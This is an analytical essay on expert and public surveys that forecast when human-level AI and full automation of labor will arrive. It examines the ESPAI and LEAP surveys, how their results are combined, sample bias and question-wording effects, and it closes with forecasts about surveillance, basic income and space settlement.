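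There is a case for giving extreme answers more weight. If one forecaster says 10% and another lowers their forecast from 1% to 0.1%, the second now thinks the event is ten times less likely, but the mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.05%. Averaging the odds geometrically (taking the square root of their product) gives 3.2% before the change and 1.0% after. This is attractive if the extreme forecasts are well founded, but dangerous if they are just overconfident. It isn't practical with ESPAI, because in almost any year many of the curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% determines the result.

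Adamczewski also proposes a single headline forecast that combines the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, arguing that the two definitions describe nearly the same thing. With flexible curves and the median, this forecast gives full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Individual probabilities still vary widely, with the middle half running from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

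One reason to combine the questions is that other authors tend to report the answer to only one. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI, FAOL or both. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both. Readers of those six would think that AI researchers expect human-level machines around 2047, and might never learn that the same survey produced a date of 2116 for FAOL.

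That seems a good reason to always report both dates, but a weaker reason to merge them. If respondents understood "every task" and "every occupation" as different achievements, the merged date of 2073 applies to neither. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging is an improvement, and has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. The recommendation to show how widely people disagree is hard to dispute, and Adamczewski makes it with much more confidence.

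### LEAP's two-part question

LEAP's panel is smaller and more mixed than ESPAI's sample. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), LEAP runs monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists.

In the wave of April 20 to May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute first asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

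It is tempting to set the experts' 2050 beside ESPAI's 2047 and conclude that expert opinion has hardly changed since 2023. But the two numbers differ in almost every respect:

| | ESPAI's 2047 | LEAP's 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | October 2023 | April–May 2026 |
| Event | HLMI exists | Most panelists agree that AGI exists |
| Physical work | Included | Left out |
| Cost | Below that of human workers | Up to five times that of human workers |
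| Assumption | No major disruption of science | The event happens before 2100 |
| Method of combining | Mean of fitted curves | Median of answers |

The assumption in the LEAP column makes the most obvious difference. It has only an 80% probability, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the chance rises steadily between the last two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the group's medians as if one person had given them all, but 2057 is a fairer comparison with 2047 than 2050 is.

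On that reading, LEAP's experts look more cautious than ESPAI's respondents. ESPAI's average curve for HLMI reached 20% in 2031, eight years earlier than LEAP's. Yet LEAP's experts had seen two and a half more years of progress and were forecasting a machine that wouldn't have to do physical tasks.

Part of the explanation may be that LEAP's question is about a vote. A system could meet the definition before most of the panel accepts that it does, especially since the definition covers every primarily non-physical occupation and nobody is likely to test them all. The system also has to be commercially available, so one that a company keeps to itself wouldn't count. Both requirements would tend to make the date later. The definition isn't entirely settled, because a footnote in the institute's summary describes a stricter one, under which AI has to beat top human performance on the vast majority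 of non-physical tasks.

Questions about votes are also easy to misreport. The essay *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* (2025) criticizes how the institute reported a different question, about how fast AI would progress by 2030. Panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" progress in 2030, but the institute's report presented the result as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ greatly, since a forecaster who is sure that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 40% to the question about percentages, but close to 0% if asked for the probability that a majority will choose it. The AGI question asks for the probability of a majority, which avoids that confusion but still isn't the probability that AGI will exist.

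The next wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophes and other serious harms, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The spring forecasts of when AGI will arrive therefore seem to be LEAP's most recent.

### Whether the samples are biased

Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. This could happen if people who expect human-level AI soon are more willing to respond. It could also happen when people choose a career, since someone who thinks human-level AI is a fantasy has less reason to go into AI research.

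The ESPAI team has good evidence on who responds to its survey. In 2023 its invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of the recipients responded. Surveys of this size often have lower response rates, and AI Impacts points to a similar 2025 survey of AI researchers that got 4%. The ESPAI invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so people couldn't easily decide whether to respond based on their views. The team offered everyone $50, after a pilot showed that payment substantially raised the response rate. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it.

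Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited authors and people in Asia were also less likely to respond. The team found no significant link between most of these characteristics and forecasts for HLMI, but some of the checks were weak. For instance, the comparison by career length split people into four groups of 36 to 65 people each, too few to rule out differences of several years in their forecasts.

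Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. If people in Asia are underrepresented, a balanced sample would give a slightly earlier date than 2047, whereas critics usually suspect it would give a later one.

Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the survey either. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would arrive. AI Impacts adds that the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both for the whole sample and for people who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI. This comparison is a check on the extinction figure, but it doesn't test the dates.

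Comparing public information can't show what the 85% who didn't respond believe. In 2024 the team included a link where people could explain why they were declining. Twelve people used it, and two said one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research. Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are too few to settle much. Still, a large non-response bias seems unlikely, because people knew little about the survey when they decided whether to open it.

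Even if every author at all six venues had answered, the result would still be the opinion of people who publish at AI conferences. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that this is a problem because long-range predictions about AI depend heavily on three beliefs that aren't technical: whether intelligence can exist without biology, what period a forecast should cover, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating or levels off. They want a broader definition of who counts as an expert.

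Fisher and Severini's best example dates from 1904, when the historian Henry Adams derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production was doubling. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams had data on coal, but he wrongly assumed that one exponential trend showed where history as a whole was going. They find similar assumptions in more recent writing about AI, such as Ray Kurzweil's prediction that human and machine intelligence will merge in the 2040s.

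The ESPAI data offer some support for this view, since fewer than 1% of the people who had to name a year for a 50% chance of FAOL answered "never". A survey of philosophers or historians might well find more people who reject the idea outright.

But AI researchers clearly don't share a single doctrine about timing, since they split into two camps over FAOL. They also respond to events. Their HLMI date moved by 13 years in just over a year, and a fixed philosophy of history seems unlikely to explain that. Excitement around ChatGPT might explain it, but that wouldn't mean anyone's judgment had improved.

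Who answers a survey can affect the results as much as what it asks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, based on a 2025 survey open to anyone. People who seek out a survey like that are probably unusually interested in rapid progress. But its definition is also easier to meet than ESPAI's because it leaves out physical work, so the sample can't account for the whole gap between the two surveys' dates.

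LEAP allows a cleaner comparison because different groups answer the same questions. One question was when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public answered 2037. Superforecasters, who were not selected for an interest in AI, answered 2028, and they also gave an earlier date than the experts for AGI. If a career in AI makes people too optimistic, something else must have made superforecasters too optimistic as well, perhaps reading the experts.

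## Experiments that change only the wording

To test how much wording matters, researchers write two versions of a question and randomly assign each person to see one of them. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average in experience, optimism and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause. Comparing two surveys that give different dates can't show how much the wording matters, because the surveys usually differ in several ways at once.

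Random assignment gives each expert only one version of the question. If experts were asked both, many would notice the connection and adjust their second answer to fit the first. But random assignment shows only the effect on a group, not how a particular expert would have answered the other version.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person to either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions for the whole survey. If wording made no difference, both groups would have produced roughly the same curve. In 2023, the average curve for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years among the 837 people who gave probabilities, but after 17 years among the 875 who gave years.

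That is the difference between 2057 and 2040. The published date of 2047 comes from pooling the two groups, so it depends partly on the choice to make them equal in size. If three quarters of the same experts had received fixed-probabilities questions, the published date would have been earlier.

The raw answers show the effect without any curve fitting. These are the median answers about HLMI, which Adamczewski reports for 2023 and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) for the first survey:

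| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15, 40 and 100 years | 1%, 10% and 30% |
| 2023 | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

In 2023, respondents asked for years gave 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. Those asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40 years, which is twice as long in both cases.

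The raw medians (20 and 40 years) are a little later than the fitted results (17 and 34 years), almost entirely because ESPAI's published curves are means, not medians. For the people who named probabilities, the mean answers were 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 35 years, very close to the fitted 34, so the gamma curves hardly affect the result here.

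Among respondents who gave years, a few enormous answers raise the mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI to 1,310 years, so the only useful average is that of the fitted curves. The averaged curve can reach 50% slightly before the median respondent's does, because by then the curves of those who expect HLMI soon are close to 100% and most of the slower curves have reached about 10%.

One likely reason that people who name years give earlier forecasts is that being asked for a date encourages them to ignore the futures in which the event never happens. The 2023 data partly fit this idea. Among the people who named probabilities, at least 15% gave HLMI no more than a 10% chance of arriving within 40 years. Almost no one who named years was this doubtful, and at least 85% of them expected HLMI to reach a 10% chance within 20 years.

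But the optimists in the two groups differ too. At least 15% of the people who named years thought HLMI would be 90% likely within 15 years. Among those who named probabilities, no more than about 15% gave a probability above 75%, even for 20 years. The whole range of opinion is earlier among the people who named years, so neglect of "never" can't fully explain the difference.

### The effect in other years and groups

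The effect has appeared in every ESPAI with published results. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported preliminary figures of 46 years for people who gave probabilities and 29 years for people who gave years. By 2023, both figures had fallen by 12 years, to 34 and 17.

The wording changed the forecast by 17 years in 2023, but it made no difference to how much the forecast had changed since 2022. ESPAI is therefore better evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner than it is for any particular arrival date.

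The 2016 results also cover individual occupations. AI Impacts concluded that asking for probabilities at fixed years always led to later forecasts than asking people to name years, but the size of the effect varied a lot. For truck drivers, both groups put a 50% chance of full automation 10 years away, but those who named years gave a 90% chance within 20 years, while the fixed-years group gave 75%. For surgeons, the 50% point was 30 years away for those who named years and 50 for the fixed-years group. For AI researchers, those who named years put a 50% chance 50 years away, while the fixed-years group gave 10% for the same period.

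The effect also appears for nearer events. For retail salespeople in 2023, the median answer from people asked about 2043 was a 50% chance. Among people asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

While preparing the 2016 survey, AI Impacts tried its questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Like AI researchers, these workers gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities, according to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*. AI Impacts calls the evidence "modest" and says it hadn't seen the bias elsewhere. However, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) cites two earlier forecasting studies that found differences between the two forms of question.

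Several early surveys of AI experts asked only fixed-probabilities questions, so ESPAI's pooled date is the wrong figure to compare with theirs. The closest equivalent from 2023 is the raw median of 20 years, or 2043.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is far larger. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. In the raw answers from 2016, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. By 2023 these had risen to 30% and 2%.

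The survey also assigned people to questions at random, so the gap isn't due to different kinds of people answering each set. But the two sets of questions differ in at least three ways. One set says "task" and the other "occupation". Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and only the FAOL question comes at the end of a series about particular occupations. The experiment shows that the differences between the sets together affect the answers, but it can't show which ones are responsible. The comparison between years and probabilities is easier to interpret because the event stays the same and only the form of the answer changes.

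**Different meanings.** AI Impacts seems to have meant both questions to be about the same achievement, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Its 2022 questionnaire put the occupation questions under the heading "HLMI via jobs" (AI Impacts, 2022).

In the discussion under the essay *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), an author of the institute's report described equating tasks with occupations as "reasonably disputed". The word "task" suggests something short and well defined, whereas a job also involves deciding what to do next, handling surprises and answering for the result.

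Respondents may well have read the words that way, but that wouldn't explain everything. In the combined forecast for 2023, HLMI came before AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Solving such a problem is a single task, so it can't come later than the ability to do every task. This contradiction doesn't involve the word "occupation". A simpler explanation is that people who answer the HLMI question aren't thinking of the hardest tasks.

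The assumption that science continues without major disruption can explain only a small part of the gap, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, and that the forecasts differ only because the FAOL ones allow for wars and other disasters. The HLMI curve gives a 50% chance by 2047 if science continues undisturbed, while the FAOL curve is still below 20% in that year. If p is the chance of no major disruption by 2047, the overall chance of the event is at least 0.5 × p. For that to be below 20%, p must be below 40%, so the chance of a major disruption by 2047 would have to be above 60%.

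Respondents would therefore need to think that a major disruption of science before 2047 was more than 60% likely, and that it would always delay the event past that year. Some researchers may be that pessimistic, but the average one is unlikely to be.

**The series of occupations.** Before the question about FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an existing occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and date that too. The median answers from 2016 look like this:

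| | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 95% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 91.5% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 10% |
| One of the last occupations | 100 | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 90 | 3% |
| HLMI (asked separately) | 40 | 30% (within 40 years) |

The answers for FAOL are almost the same as those for the respondent's own example of a late occupation, and the two dates later moved by similar amounts. Grace and colleagues found that, among people who named years, the 50% date for the late occupation moved 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the date for FAOL moved 38 years earlier. The date for HLMI moved only 12 years earlier, although a more distant date can move further.

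Many people therefore seem to have based their answer for FAOL on the answer they had just given. This is logical, because full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated. That leaves open whether the series made their forecasts better or worse.

Asking about individual occupations first may have made the answers worse by encouraging people to space them out. Someone who has given 10 years for truck drivers and 50 for AI researchers might feel obliged to give a later date for the next item, and then a still later one for "all occupations". If so, the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) is too late.

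Alternatively, the series may have reminded people of obstacles they overlooked when answering the HLMI question, in which case the HLMI date is too early. In 2023, respondents' examples of occupations that would be automated late were most often computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77). Many respondents were evidently thinking of work like their own, whose difficulties they know well.

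The available data can't separate these possibilities, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. A better experiment would independently vary whether the question says "task" or "occupation", whether it includes the assumption about disruption, and whether it comes before or after the series. With a sample the size of ESPAI's in 2023, each of the eight versions would go to nearly 350 people, enough to detect effects of several decades.

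### Percentages or odds

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a study of human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes a tournament the institute ran in 2022, in which superforecasters and specialists estimated threats to humanity. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and a 2% chance that AI would be the cause.

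In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X" and gave them ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing on tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

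The estimate for extinction had fallen by a factor of 750,000 from 5% (1 in 20). In the first survey, the median respondent considered extinction by AI about 6,000 times as likely as being killed by lightning, but in the follow-up it was considered 100 times less likely than that.

The change is very large, but its cause is unclear because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, and either could have lowered the answers. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the example about the president, so that example may have influenced respondents. Percentages might also raise answers, because someone who means "extremely unlikely" will more naturally write 1% than 0.00001%. To separate the two causes, researchers could give one group odds without examples and another group percentages with them.

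In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but overestimate it once a question makes them think about it. This could easily affect the early part of the FAOL curve, or any question about a space settlement within ten years. A forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI is presumably much less affected.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' knowledge and mathematical training might partly protect them. They also point to an ESPAI result that doesn't fit the idea that high estimates come from inexperience with small probabilities. Among respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of machines smarter than humans, 71% gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little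 about them. This is weak evidence, because people who are worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

### Do experts have a settled belief?

These experiments may mean that each expert has a belief about when machines will match humans, and that every form of question distorts it a little. Researchers could then get closer to what experts really think by asking in several ways and averaging the answers. A more troubling reading is that most experts have no such belief until someone asks, and then produce a number from whatever the question brings to mind. In that case, averaging their answers would bring researchers no closer to a real belief.

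Adamczewski acknowledges that purists might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", but still favors combining the answers because readers need a usable result. Adamczewski also points out that ESPAI's published curves have always merged fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to merging HLMI with FAOL should object to that too. This argument is only partly convincing, because years and probabilities are two ways of describing one curve for one event, whereas it is still unclear whether respondents see HLMI and FAOL as one event.

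Several findings suggest that respondents don't just make up their answers on the spot. In all three surveys, people who had studied in North America expected HLMI much later than people who had studied in Asia. We wouldn't expect such a large difference if the answers were made up. Grace and colleagues used the 2016 data to estimate the effects of place of study and question wording together, while controlling for gender, citations and seniority. Their results imply that a North American education made the expected wait for HLMI about 2.9 times as long as an Asian one, while fixed-years questions made it only about 1.4 times as long as fixed-probabilities questions.

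People also hold on to their views when others argue with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed their forecasts for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. But the participants had signed up for months of forecasting and probably had firmer opinions than a researcher who fills in a 16-minute questionnaire.

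The most direct test would be to ask the same people again. Zhang's *Forecasting AI Progress* comes closest, because it compared 49 researchers' answers with those they gave in the 2016 survey. But 49 people are too few for a precise comparison, and they could have changed their minds for good reasons in the three years between surveys. Researchers would need to measure how closely each person's two answers agree, ideally given only a few weeks apart, when little has happened in AI to change anyone's mind.

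Most experts seem to have a rough idea of whether human-level machines are close or far away, and they revise it after events such as the progress of 2023. But that idea is probably too vague for them to choose between 17 years and 34, so their answer depends on the form of the question. If so, the range 2040 to 2057 summarizes the 2023 answers about HLMI better than 2047 does, even before allowing for disagreement among the experts or for the much later answers about FAOL.

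### Which form is more accurate?

Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts of events decades away. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in earlier research and averaged the two. The experiment by Abbas and colleagues slightly favored the equivalent of fixed-years questions, but newer evidence favors fixed probabilities.

For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online for a series of seven surveys, five of them about forecasting. The forecasting questions concerned quantities that would soon be known, such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble on May 31, 2024. In one format, people divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. In the other, they named the values that matched fixed probabilities of 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

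Everyone answered the same two sets of questions in the first and fifth surveys, but with the formats swapped. The researchers then checked whether people who were accurate in one survey were also accurate in the other. The correlation between people's accuracy scores in the two surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Zhu and colleagues recommend the fixed-probabilities format, especially for spotting talented forecasters.

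This finding is about consistency and doesn't show that fixed probabilities make forecasts more accurate. The researchers scored the two formats with different formulas, so the scores aren't comparable. Their simulations also suggest that the formula for fixed ranges is poor at separating good forecasters from bad ones when events turn out as expected, which could explain some of the difference in consistency. The fixed-probabilities format also confused some people, who gave values that went down where they should have gone up.

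ESPAI could provide better evidence about which form produces more accurate forecasts. Since 2016, its respondents have used both forms to forecast dozens of narrower achievements, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Researchers could score the forecasts from each form separately. But the form that works better for events a few years away might not do so for HLMI.

### Experiments on social questions

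Almost all of this evidence is about what machines will be able to do. ESPAI also includes a few wording tests on social questions, where the effects were much smaller.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Of those whose question had no time limit, 47% gave a chance of at least 10%, compared with 41% of those given a limit of 100 years. The third question covered only disasters caused by humans being unable to control AI, and 51% of those who saw it gave a chance of at least 10%.

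That last result is in the wrong order, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster. The difference of four percentage points could be luck, but the 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with a median of 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI in general, which Grace called weird. Naming a specific cause may make the disaster easier to imagine.

In another test, respondents said how much society should prioritize research on AI safety. Half saw four examples of such research, and the other half saw the same four plus a fifth, about measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference to their answers.

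No comparable experiment seems to exist for mass surveillance, basic income or space settlement. In the discussion of *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, the LEAP report's author said that the panel's surveys include tests of wording and that results would follow, but didn't say which subjects the tests cover. If one study asks when a basic income will arrive and another asks how likely a space settlement is by 2050, nobody can yet say how much of the difference between their forecasts comes from the form of the question.

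## Surveys and Delphi studies on surveillance, basic income and space settlement

Researchers have rarely asked experts when mass surveillance, a basic income or a permanent space settlement will arrive. They have mostly asked how much concern a change deserves, whether AI will make things better or worse, or what governments ought to do. Only a few of the resulting percentages are probabilities that something will happen, though the others can be mistaken for forecasts.

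### Surveillance

In surveys from 2022 and 2023, 73% of AI researchers thought that authoritarian control through AI deserved serious concern, 83% of US local officials expected AI to increase surveillance, and 79% of a group of technology experts expected AI to be bad for privacy. None of the respondents gave a probability, so these percentages show how many people held each view, not how likely they thought mass surveillance was.

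In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 researchers eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. 73% said the scenario "Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population" deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

People can be very concerned about something unlikely if it would be bad enough. Suppose one researcher sees a 5% chance of a dictatorship that AI makes permanent, and another is almost certain that existing dictatorships will get slightly better at censorship. Both might report "substantial" concern. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate how likely a scenario seemed from how disastrous it seemed.

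The scenario would also be hard to date. It concerns rulers who are already authoritarian, so it could come true without surveillance spreading to any new country. Respondents who thought it was already happening could still have called it extremely concerning.

Even the order of the eleven scenarios depends on which levels of concern count. If the top two levels count, misinformation (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) rank first and second, and authoritarian control ties for third with AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. If only "extreme" concern counts, authoritarian control is still third, but AI helping dangerous groups falls to fifth, behind economic inequality.

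The local officials predicted only the direction in which surveillance would change. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, report two surveys of elected officials from places with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse, a nonprofit, drew random samples from its list of officials, of whom 524 completed the survey in 2022 and 504 in 2023. They rated how AI would affect various things between 2025 and 2050, on a five-point scale from "strongly decrease" to "strongly increase".

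Each official saw only some of the questions, so a little over half of the 1,028 answered the one about surveillance. Of those, 83% expected surveillance to increase in their own communities.

That percentage is a share of people, which can be very different from a probability. If every official thought an increase was 60% likely, they would probably all choose "increase", and the result would be 100%. The scale also has no units, so "somewhat increase" could mean a few more license-plate readers. Nor does it define how much surveillance counts as mass surveillance.

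Hatz and colleagues found no significant change between 2022 and 2023 in any of the officials' expectations about AI's effects, even though ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier at about the same time. Perhaps officials think surveillance depends more on cameras, budgets and laws than on chatbots. But 83% were already on one side of such a coarse scale, so the survey could easily have missed a real change.

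The officials were partly predicting the decisions of people like themselves. Eighty percent thought stricter data privacy rules would benefit the country, but more opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition. They would presumably accept some of the surveillance they expect.

*Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040* (Rainie and Anderson, 2024) reports on a canvass that Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center ran in October and November 2023. Respondents judged whether AI's impact on each of 25 aspects of life would be more positive or more negative by 2040, and about 250 people answered each question. On privacy, 34% chose "somewhat more negative" and 45% chose "far more negative". On basic human rights, the two negative answers totaled 54%. The sample wasn't random, and neither was the one in the center's later canvass about 2035.

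Privacy and surveillance overlap, but someone could expect companies to leak and sell far more personal data without expecting any government to track its whole population. The experts' written answers are more specific. From these, Rainie and Anderson picked out the idea that authoritarians will create "fully surveilled and socially controlled states". That describes mass surveillance, and the question set a date of 2040, but it didn't ask for a probability.

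The center put many of the same questions to a representative sample of 1,021 American adults, who, unlike the experts, could answer "not sure". Of all respondents, 66% expected AI to be bad for privacy and 41% expected it to be bad for human rights, lower shares than among the experts. Among those who gave an opinion, the figures were about 80% and 59%, slightly higher than the experts'. The extra answer option may therefore explain the entire apparent gap between the public and the experts.

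### Basic income: wanting it and expecting it

Forecasters have put probabilities on a basic income, though mostly for the next few years. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a policy that would give every American adult $1,000 a month without conditions, funded by a 15% value-added tax. The median economist gave the United States less than a 1% chance of adopting this or something similar by the end of 2026. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so the deadline was at most 15 months away.

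The economists also said whether they supported the policy. These are their answers for four of the six proposals in the survey:

| Policy | Economists in favor | Median chance of adoption by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 71.8% | 10% |
| Large federal program to speed up AI research | 55.8% | 15% |
| Basic income | 37.4% | Below 1% |
| Guaranteed federal jobs | 13.7% | Below 1% |

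The last column can be read as a ranking by likelihood because the same people judged every policy for the same country and deadline. It differs from the ranking by support. Economists liked retraining best but thought the research program was more likely, and more than a third supported a basic income, which the typical economist considered almost impossible in the short run. A drawback of near deadlines is that a basic income and a job guarantee both end up close to zero, so readers can't tell from the column which is more likely in the long run.

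Support for a basic income depends on the details of the proposal. The median economist thought this version would leave economic growth in 2030 unchanged but reduce the share of adults in the labor force by two percentage points. The 38.2% of economists who opposed it mostly objected that people would work less and that the tax would hold back the economy. Some of them might have answered differently if the proposal had used another tax. Support was 34.6% among AI experts, 39.5% among superforecasters and 47.9% among the general public.

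In their written explanations, many respondents said that rapid AI progress would make new policies more likely in the long term, and some said it would make a basic income inevitable. Karger and colleagues asked about the probability of adoption only up to 2026, so the survey doesn't show how many respondents agreed or when they expected adoption. The same respondents forecast growth and employment in 2050 under rapid progress, so the survey could easily have included a matching question about adoption.

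On a 2024 question at Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, 57 forecasters gave a combined probability of 5% that at least one government among the United States, Britain, China and the EU's member states would enact a basic income before 2030. That covers 30 countries, because the EU has 27 members. If all 30 were equally likely to act and decided independently, the probability for each would be less than 0.2%. Some countries are much more likely to act than others, and they influence each other, but the probability for a typical country must still be very low.

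Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* sets its deadline by the arrival of AGI, not by a calendar date. The combined forecast of 181 people is 25%. They are much less confident than the respondents who called a basic income inevitable, perhaps because five years is a short time to set up a new tax and benefit system.

Turning the 25% into a forecast for a particular year also requires a date for AGI. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 could calculate a 0.5 × 25%, or about 13%, chance that AGI arrives by then and a basic income exists five years later. A full forecast would have to add the chance that a country introduces a basic income without AGI, and allow for the possibility that the timing of AGI affects the politics.

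### The Millennium Project's view of 2050

The best-known expert figure about basic income and the distant future is a recommendation. It comes from a Delphi study by the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, in which 298 experts exchanged comments and ratings on a shared online platform. *2050* (Daheim and Wintermann, 2016) reports that just under 60% considered a basic income "indispensable" or "very important" in the long term. Under the headline "60 Percent of Experts in favour of the Basic Income", this result could easily be mistaken for a prediction.

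The same experts rated a dozen possible policies for effectiveness and probability. On a scale from 0 to 5, a switch to a basic income scored 2.48 for probability, compared with 3.20 for retraining and 3.26 for incentives to create highly skilled jobs. A score of 2.48 can't be converted into a percentage because the points on the scale have no defined meaning. Like the economists ten years later, these experts wanted some policies more than they expected them.

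The recommendation is based on a forecast of high unemployment. On average, the experts expected the global rate to rise from about 6% to 24% by 2050. Those with more experience of forecasting expected 27%, and those with less expected 21%. But they had been asked to assume that social systems and the organization of work would hardly change. The 24% is therefore a forecast for a world that hasn't adapted, and presumably hasn't introduced a basic income, so using it to predict a basic income would contradict its main assumption.

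Economists expect much less unemployment, at least for the United States. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist forecast 5% unemployment in 2050, or 6% if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. AI experts forecast 8% in the rapid case. The surveys cover different populations, and people who leave the labor force don't count as unemployed, but the difference is still large. It probably helps explain why the futurists favored a basic income more than the economists did. If so, the two groups disagree more about future unemployment than about basic income itself.

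The Millennium Project followed up with a second Delphi study, this time of 121 people from 43 countries. According to The Millennium Project's *Results from the Real-Time Delphi on government actions to address issues* (2018), they rated 22 government actions from 1 to 10 for effectiveness and feasibility by 2050. Two of the actions concerned a basic income:

- Calculating whether and when a basic income would be affordable scored 6.65 for effectiveness and 6.02 for feasibility.
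- Coordinating with other countries before introducing one, to avoid mass migration towards the countries that pay it, scored 6.28 and 5.07. It was the least feasible of the 22 actions.

The scores show that the panel saw a serious political obstacle. They don't measure how feasible the panel thought a basic income would be, because neither action was to introduce one.

The Millennium Project also wrote three stories about the world of 2050, *Future Work/Technology 2050 Global Scenarios* (2018), which more than 450 futurists and others reviewed. In one, European countries experiment with a basic income in the 2020s, but only Finland and Switzerland can afford it. Most other countries have to wait until the mid-2030s, when new technology has cut the cost of living and increased tax revenue. Later recessions force some governments to reduce the payments for several years.

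This story of a basic income in the mid-2030s was written so that workshops in 20 countries could discuss what to do. It requires a lower cost of living, new taxes on robots and carbon, and an early form of AGI, all within about 15 years. Each added condition makes the story more convincing but less probable, so it would be a mistake to cite it as an expert forecast, though it is still useful for discussion.

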